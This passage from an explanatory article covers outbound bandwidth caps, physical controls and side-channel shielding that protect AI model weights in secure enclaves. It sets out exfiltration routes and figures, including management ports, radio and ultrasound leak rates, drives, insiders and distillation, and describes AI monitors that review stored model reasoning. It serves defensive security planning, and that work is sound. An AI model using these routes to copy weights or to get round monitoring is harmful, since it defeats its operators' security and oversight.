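| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
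| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Contest maths (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its work again, which it can do without the enclave. Opus's ten bits added nine points in geometry and much less elsewhere, and on the AIME problems Haiku did better without the bits. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

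Even these gains may be overstated. The paper says in one place that Opus had the correct answer during these runs, but in an appendix that it used its own solution. A separate comparison withheld the correct answer from Opus and let a judge stop the questions early. Over eight sets of problems, the average share fixed fell from 26.6% to 22.0%, while Haiku on its own fixed 21.9%. The comparison made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unclear.

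In the transcripts, ten good answers often didn't help because Haiku asked the wrong questions. Sometimes it asked about every step of a solution that started from a wrong premise, and Opus truthfully confirmed the steps. On programming problems, it tended to ask about side issues, such as whether to check for negative inputs, when the bug was elsewhere. When Opus also wrote the questions, results on the Python and expert problems clearly improved, to 51.5% and 13.1%. Better questions would therefore help, but a small model that knows what to ask is already close to solving the problem.

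The scheme could still serve as the first of several attempts. The enclave can run the small model to the end and compare its revised answer with the strong model's. If the revised answer is good enough, the enclave sends only ten bits. Otherwise it sends a short rewrite or the full compressed text. The customer has to wait, since nothing can appear on the screen until the questions are over. Judging whether an answer is good enough is also much harder for an essay or advice than for an arithmetic problem, and the researchers tested only problems with checkable answers.

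If ten bits were ever enough for a 1,000-token answer, the rack would need only 7.2 kbit/s, and copying the 750 GB of weights at that rate would take 26 years. The researchers therefore suggest giving the most capable model the strictest limit and letting weaker models outside write the text.

### Keeping text and people inside

A simpler way to reduce traffic is to keep text in the enclave if nobody outside needs to read it. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the traffic elevenfold. Greenblatt also pointed out that when a company has its model write several answers and picks the best, it can choose inside the enclave and send only that answer.

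Keeping the model's reasoning inside the enclave means that customers can't check it for mistakes and security teams can't check it for signs that the model is misbehaving. Greenblatt proposed storing everything inside, having another AI read it, and sending out only what that AI flags. Storage is cheap, since a rack's text fills about 124 GB a day at two bytes per token. A flagged conversation of 5,500 tokens is only 11 KB, so investigators could fetch many of them. But, as with logs kept inside, an intruder might be able to tamper with the stored text or with the AI that reads it. Follow-up questions also become more complicated, because the enclave has to find and reload the reasoning from earlier in the conversation.

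Code written by AI agents is harder to keep behind the link when the agents also need to run it. Running it next to the model would avoid sending it out, but would put untested programs on the machines that hold the weights. The SL5 draft rules this out, so sending the code out has to use some of the outbound allowance.

People can also work closer to the model. Greenblatt described a middle zone beside the enclave, where approved researchers use machines with their own capped link to the outside world. Much of their data never has to leave the building. He suggested subsidising outside customers to run their heavy workloads there too.

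With a middle zone, the company could use a faster link out of the enclave. If that link ran at 100 Mbit/s and the one from the middle zone to the outside at 1 Mbit/s, a thief could get the 750 GB copy into the middle zone in 17 hours but would need 69 days to get it out of the building over the network. Meanwhile, the weights would be sitting on machines built for research, near many more people who could carry them out on a drive. The company would have to search everyone who leaves and limit who may enter, and researchers would have to travel to the site or live near it. Thiergart and colleagues would require less travel, since their wider network can include offices in other cities, but each office has to meet the same physical standards.

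### Carrying the rest by hand

Anything still too large to send under the cap, such as a new model for another enclave, has to travel on encrypted drives. Delivering a 28 TB hard drive in six hours averages about 10 Gbit/s, ten thousand times the speed of a 1 Mbit/s link.

The same drive holds two full copies of the 12 TB model, or 37 of the 750 GB copy. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drive in transit, but not if an intruder in the enclave writes the weights to a drive that staff believe contains research data and someone at the destination has the key. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance, and recommend enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between them. The approvers can check who is asking for a drive and where it is going,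 but they can't see what is on it.

A company can limit the damage from such a mistake by using smaller drives. If a week's research data fits in 64 GB, staff can carry it on a 64 GB drive, and a thief would need 12 deliveries to get a 750 GB copy of the weights out. Drives that carry whole models between enclaves have to be large, but the company should need few of those trips and can plan each one in advance.

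Drives also slow research. Someone who could have downloaded a file in a minute now has to request it, wait for approval and delivery, and may then find it was the wrong file. Researchers who face that delay every week will look for ways around it or press the company to install a faster link.

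## Routes the cap does not cover

A thief can send weights out over a data center's internet connection or carry them out physically, for example on a hard drive, according to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. An outbound cap slows only the network route, and only if no other path leads out of the enclave. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway likewise works only if physical monitoring of the building forces all traffic through it.

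### Cables and link hardware

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer with its own network port, which lets staff restart or reinstall a machine whose main system has failed. These ports usually connect to a separate management network. If a 1 Gbit/s management network leads out of the enclave, a thief who gets into that network can send out the 750 GB compressed copy of a 12 TB model in 100 minutes, regardless of the cap on the official link. Power units, cooling pumps and door locks often have network connections too.

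Thiergart and colleagues require all data passing between the enclave and the rest of the company's network, including data from management ports, to go through controlled interfaces. The easiest way to comply is to keep the whole management network inside the enclave and have remote staff use text terminals over the capped link. If that link fails, someone has to repair it on site. The draft leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several secure areas share.

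A company also has to find forgotten cables, such as one left over from a test, and stop anybody from adding new ones. In the SL5 draft, the enclave sits in a secure area called a Red Zone, whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The barrier has few openings, so staff can check everything that passes through them. The design in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research goes further, with a single entrance in thick concrete walls for people, electricity and data cables.

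Where enclave traffic leaves the Red Zone, Thiergart and colleagues require a protected distribution system, meaning a sealed or alarmed pipe around the cables. *Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), from the US government's Committee on National Security Systems, sets the rules for these. A Pentagon checklist based on those rules, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), requires iron or steel pipe or ducting with every joint sealed. It bans flexible pipe and allows covers to open only at approved boxes. For cables hidden above a ceiling or below a floor, the checklist recommends an alarmed pipe, and staff test the alarm at least weekly instead of inspecting the pipe daily.

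The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Protected Distribution System Checklist* (2016) requires security staff to respond within 15 minutes. That is fast enough if somebody taps a 1 Mbit/s link, which carries about 110 MB in that time. But an added 1 Gbit/s cable could carry 112 GB, nearly all of a copy of the weights compressed 100-fold.

An accomplice could also replace the device that enforces the cap with a faster lookalike. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, and everyone without the highest clearance, including vendors' technicians, needs an escort who logs what they do. A company can make a swap easier to spot by casting the device in clear resin with reflective particles and photographing the pattern, which is hard to reproduce. It can also test the device by trying to send dummy data through it faster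 than the cap allows. The NIST control behind the cap already requires regular exfiltration tests, at an interval the company chooses. A speed test would miss a device that runs faster only after a secret signal, so the company also has to look inside a sample of the devices.

### Radio, power lines and sound

Electronics give off radio waves, cause small fluctuations on their power cables, and make sounds. An intruder can vary these to send data to a suitable receiver nearby. TEMPEST is the codename for government standards against such emissions. The SL5 draft requires Red Zones to have radio shielding and their own power conditioning, which smooths out the fluctuations, and requires staff to physically remove or disable every wireless function.

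Servers that handle protected weights also have to sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, at frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The draft's rules for rooms draw on the US government's standards for handling secret intelligence, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a room built to those recommendations falls short of 100 decibels on its own, because reaching that level takes a six-sided shield with special doors and filters. Thiergart and colleagues list whether racks need the full 100 decibels as an open question.

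The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, has estimated how much could leak by these routes and what it would cost to stop. Its paper, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), is based on a three-week survey of published research. As with the Secure Gateway Device, the suspected adversary is an operator who has signed an agreement on AI and may hide equipment inside the servers.

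The table lists some rates that researchers have reached, next to MIRI's tolerated leak and the cap that follows from RAND's suggestion for a 12 TB model. The last column is for the 750 GB copy.

| Route | Needs hidden hardware in the enclave? | Rate | Time to copy 750 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions through a 15 cm concrete wall | No | 100 kbit/s | 1.9 years |
| Fluctuations on a power line | No | 1 kbit/s | 190 years |
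| Magnetic field through metal shielding, at 1.5 m | No | 40 bit/s | 4,800 years |
| Ultrasound across 6 m of air | Yes | 180 kbit/s | 13 months |
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | Yes | 17 Mbit/s | 4 days |
| Leak that MIRI would tolerate | | 5 kbit/s | 38 years |
| Capped link, from RAND's suggestion | | 150 kbit/s | 15 months |

Most of these are laboratory results over short distances, and in a real data center someone would have to place a receiver nearby. Shielding still matters for an enclave with a low cap. If the room had bare concrete walls, an intruder who controlled only the software might add 100 kbit/s to a 150 kbit/s link. The same leak would add 1% to a 10 Mbit/s link.

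MIRI proposes to tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because stopping all leakage would be far more expensive. At 5 kbit/s, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years to leak. MIRI's figure assumes the thief doesn't compress the weights. Compressed to one bit per weight, the same model would leak in about five months, though a 12 TB model would still take decades.

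Shielding weakens the signal and transmitters inside the enclosure add noise, and both reduce the channel's capacity under Shannon's formula. To keep a radio band 1 GHz wide below 1 kbit/s, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Because the inspectors generate the noise, their sensors can subtract it or listen during brief pauses, so a spy who sends a stronger signal is more likely to be heard.

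In MIRI's example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks, and cables, air and cooling water enter through channels with at least two right-angle bends. Air gaps and soft mounts keep vibrations from passing between racks, and the cooling water falls through open air into a tank to interrupt sound traveling through the water. Each outgoing optical signal ends at the inspectors' equipment, which resends the data with its own light, much as a re-clocking device resends data with its own voltages. Inspectors also open servers at random to look for parts that don't belong.

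Power cables are the hardest route to secure because a filter that blocks every signal would also waste power. MIRI estimates that commercial filters built to government standards could still let through 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s across the 64 power cables of one group, which is more than the capped link in the table carries. Adding noise to each cable would cut this to tens of bits per second per cable, or about 2 kbit/s in total if each cable leaked 30 bit/s.

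The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy about $40 million of equipment each time. Power filters are probably the largest item, but they are mostly made to order today, and MIRI found it hard to estimate their cost in volume. Nobody has built the design, and MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on it.

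A limit of five kilobits per second for each group of eight racks is a thirtieth of the capped link's rate. Thirty groups (240 racks) leaking at that limit would together leak as much as the link carries. A company with hundreds of racks would need a stricter limit for each group, or good shielding around the whole building as well.

MIRI also assumes an opponent who loses if inspectors catch them once. A government stealing weights can lose a hidden transmitter and still keep the data it has already received. In other ways the AI company's task is easier than the inspectors', because it owns the building, chooses the equipment and can search any server without negotiating. An intruder who has never been inside can use only the equipment already there, which is why MIRI would deal with radio emissions and power lines first.

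### People and drives

The cap does not slow a thief who carries the weights out on a storage device, and the 750 GB copy would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Under the SL5 draft, people enter and leave a Red Zone through interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Greenblatt would also search and X-ray everyone who leaves, have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another, and let no equipment out. He concedes that searches could miss storage devices that contain no metal.

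Broken drives are a less obvious route, since data centers often send them back to the manufacturer. If no drives may leave, the company has to pay for replacements and destroy the old ones on site.

Thiergart and colleagues grade staff in five levels, and only people at the top level can enter a Red Zone unescorted. Those people would complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, give interviews, and repeat the checks every 13 months. But a private company can't investigate someone's past as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough without government help.

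### Hardware that arrives already altered

A supplier, or someone with access to a delivery, could alter a part before it reaches the data center. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before critical hardware goes into use, and periodically afterwards. They also want companies to buy from several suppliers and to test the security features on a sample of AI chips.

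None of these methods is reliable against a state. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. An attacker can hide a change in a circuit design bought from another company or swap a chip inside its package, and no software update can undo either.

Sampling has limits too. If a fraction p of the racks contains an altered part and inspectors always recognise one when they take a rack apart, the chance of finding at least one in n racks is:

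chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Inspecting ten racks gives a 65% chance of finding at least one altered rack if a tenth of all racks are altered, but only a 10% chance if one in a hundred is. A weight thief needs altered hardware in only one rack, whereas an operator who wants to run large secret workloads may need it in many.

The cap makes most altered hardware less useful to an attacker, because a compromised server still has to send the weights through the slow link or by some weak emission. The capped link, the power filters and any other part connected to the outside deserve the closest inspection. There are few of these parts, and a simple re-clocking device can be compared with its design chip by chip. As with other limiters, putting two of these devices from different manufacturers in series would force an attacker to alter both.

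### Changing the cap

A company can make theft easier by raising the cap to meet customer demand, even if each increase looks modest. If it started with a 1 Mbit/s link and raised the limit by 40% a quarter, the rate at which Google's traffic recently grew, the limit would be nearly 4 Mbit/s after a year, and the time to steal the 750 GB copy would fall from 69 days to 18.

The people who approve a new link therefore need to see the total outbound rate and how long stealing the weights would take at that rate, not only how much the link adds. They also need a register of every outbound link that lists its location, measured top speed, approver and approval date. Temporary links, such as those used to move a service between buildings, should have a removal date, and staff should take out the cable, not just unplug it.

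A new model can also make an old cap too high. If a company replaces a 12 TB model with one a tenth of the size, a thief could copy the weights out over the same link in a tenth of the time, and the company would need to install a slower link. The company should review the cap regularly and allow for better compression.

The SL5 draft gives companies tools to control changes to outbound links, but few rules. Each company decides which operations need two people's approval, and adding or replacing an outbound link should be among them. The company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification means much compared with certification by a government. A security chief who reports to executives who want more bandwidth is in a weak position to refuse them.

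*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the same tension among the experts consulted for it. They mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. At the report's highest security level, a company makes no exceptions to its operating rules, even when its systems are down. For a cap, that would mean leaving customers without service during an outage rather than connecting a faster cable.

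### What a perfect cap still lets out

An intruder who can't steal the model may still be able to run it inside the data center. Diverting 1% of a rack that produces 100,000 tokens per second would yield 86 million tokens a day. If that output were compressed to one bit per token, sending it out would take only about 1 kbit/s. The intruder could also have the model write and test a program inside the network, then send out only the finished program.

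Greenblatt thought an intruder using the model inside the data center would be much less bad than losing the weights, though still potentially a huge problem, and guessed that it would be hard to keep up without eventual detection. The company can cut off an intruder's access once it finds out, but it can't recall a stolen copy. The SL5 draft's ban on unsigned code and interactive coding in the enclave makes it harder to start an unauthorised job. Defending against an intruder who uses the ordinary query interface under a stolen identity would require different controls, such as logs of who asked for what.

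The intruder could also train a smaller model to imitate the protected one and steal that instead. A model with 70 billion weights compressed to one bit each would cross a 1 Mbit/s link in under a day. But the training would occupy many chips for a long time. Greenblatt thought this would be no easier than training a model elsewhere, unless chips were extremely scarce.

Algorithmic insights are small enough to leave quickly through a capped link. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights fit in a few sentences, while a complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Fifty thousand lines would take under two minutes to send over a 150 kbit/s link,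 and under an hour at 5 kbit/s, the leak rate MIRI would tolerate.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For a rival government with its own AI companies, the code may be worth more than the weights.

RAND's protections for insights look very different from a cap. The report lists 44 ways to steal them, including six specific to insights, such as casual questions to employees, surveillance and reading over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought the biggest threat was spies recruiting or talking to staff. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, so each person knows only the part they need. At the highest security level, staff do no sensitive work from home, face travel restrictions and may have living quarters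 on site. A company could reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its insights, since employees take what they know with them when they leave the building.

Anyone who receives a model's answers can train another model on them, a process called distillation. A cap does little to prevent this because the link exists to carry answers. At one bit per token, a 150 kbit/s link can carry up to 13 billion tokens a day. The SL5 network has no outside customers, so a rival would first have to break in. A public service sells answers to anyone with an account, so it has to rely on checking customers' identities, limiting how much each can buy, and hiding the model's reasoning.

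### Making the thief come in person

Greenblatt's answer to the remaining physical routes was that "forcing physical attacks seems like a big win". A hacker abroad can attack many companies from one office, try again after each failure and run little risk of arrest, whereas someone who has to enter the building can be caught at the door. A stolen password is no longer enough to get the weights, and a method that works at one site may fail at another with different guards and locks.

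The attacker that the SL5 draft assumes could still steal the weights by bribing or threatening an employee or getting its own agent hired. But few people need to enter the enclave, so the company can limit how many could help with the theft, and the two-person rule may force an attacker to recruit two of them. Keeping hackers out, by contrast, would require finding every software flaw before they do.

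This gain depends on every copy of the weights being in an equally well-protected building. A company that runs one model in ten enclaves has to watch the doors, staff and suppliers at all ten, while a thief only has to get into the weakest one.
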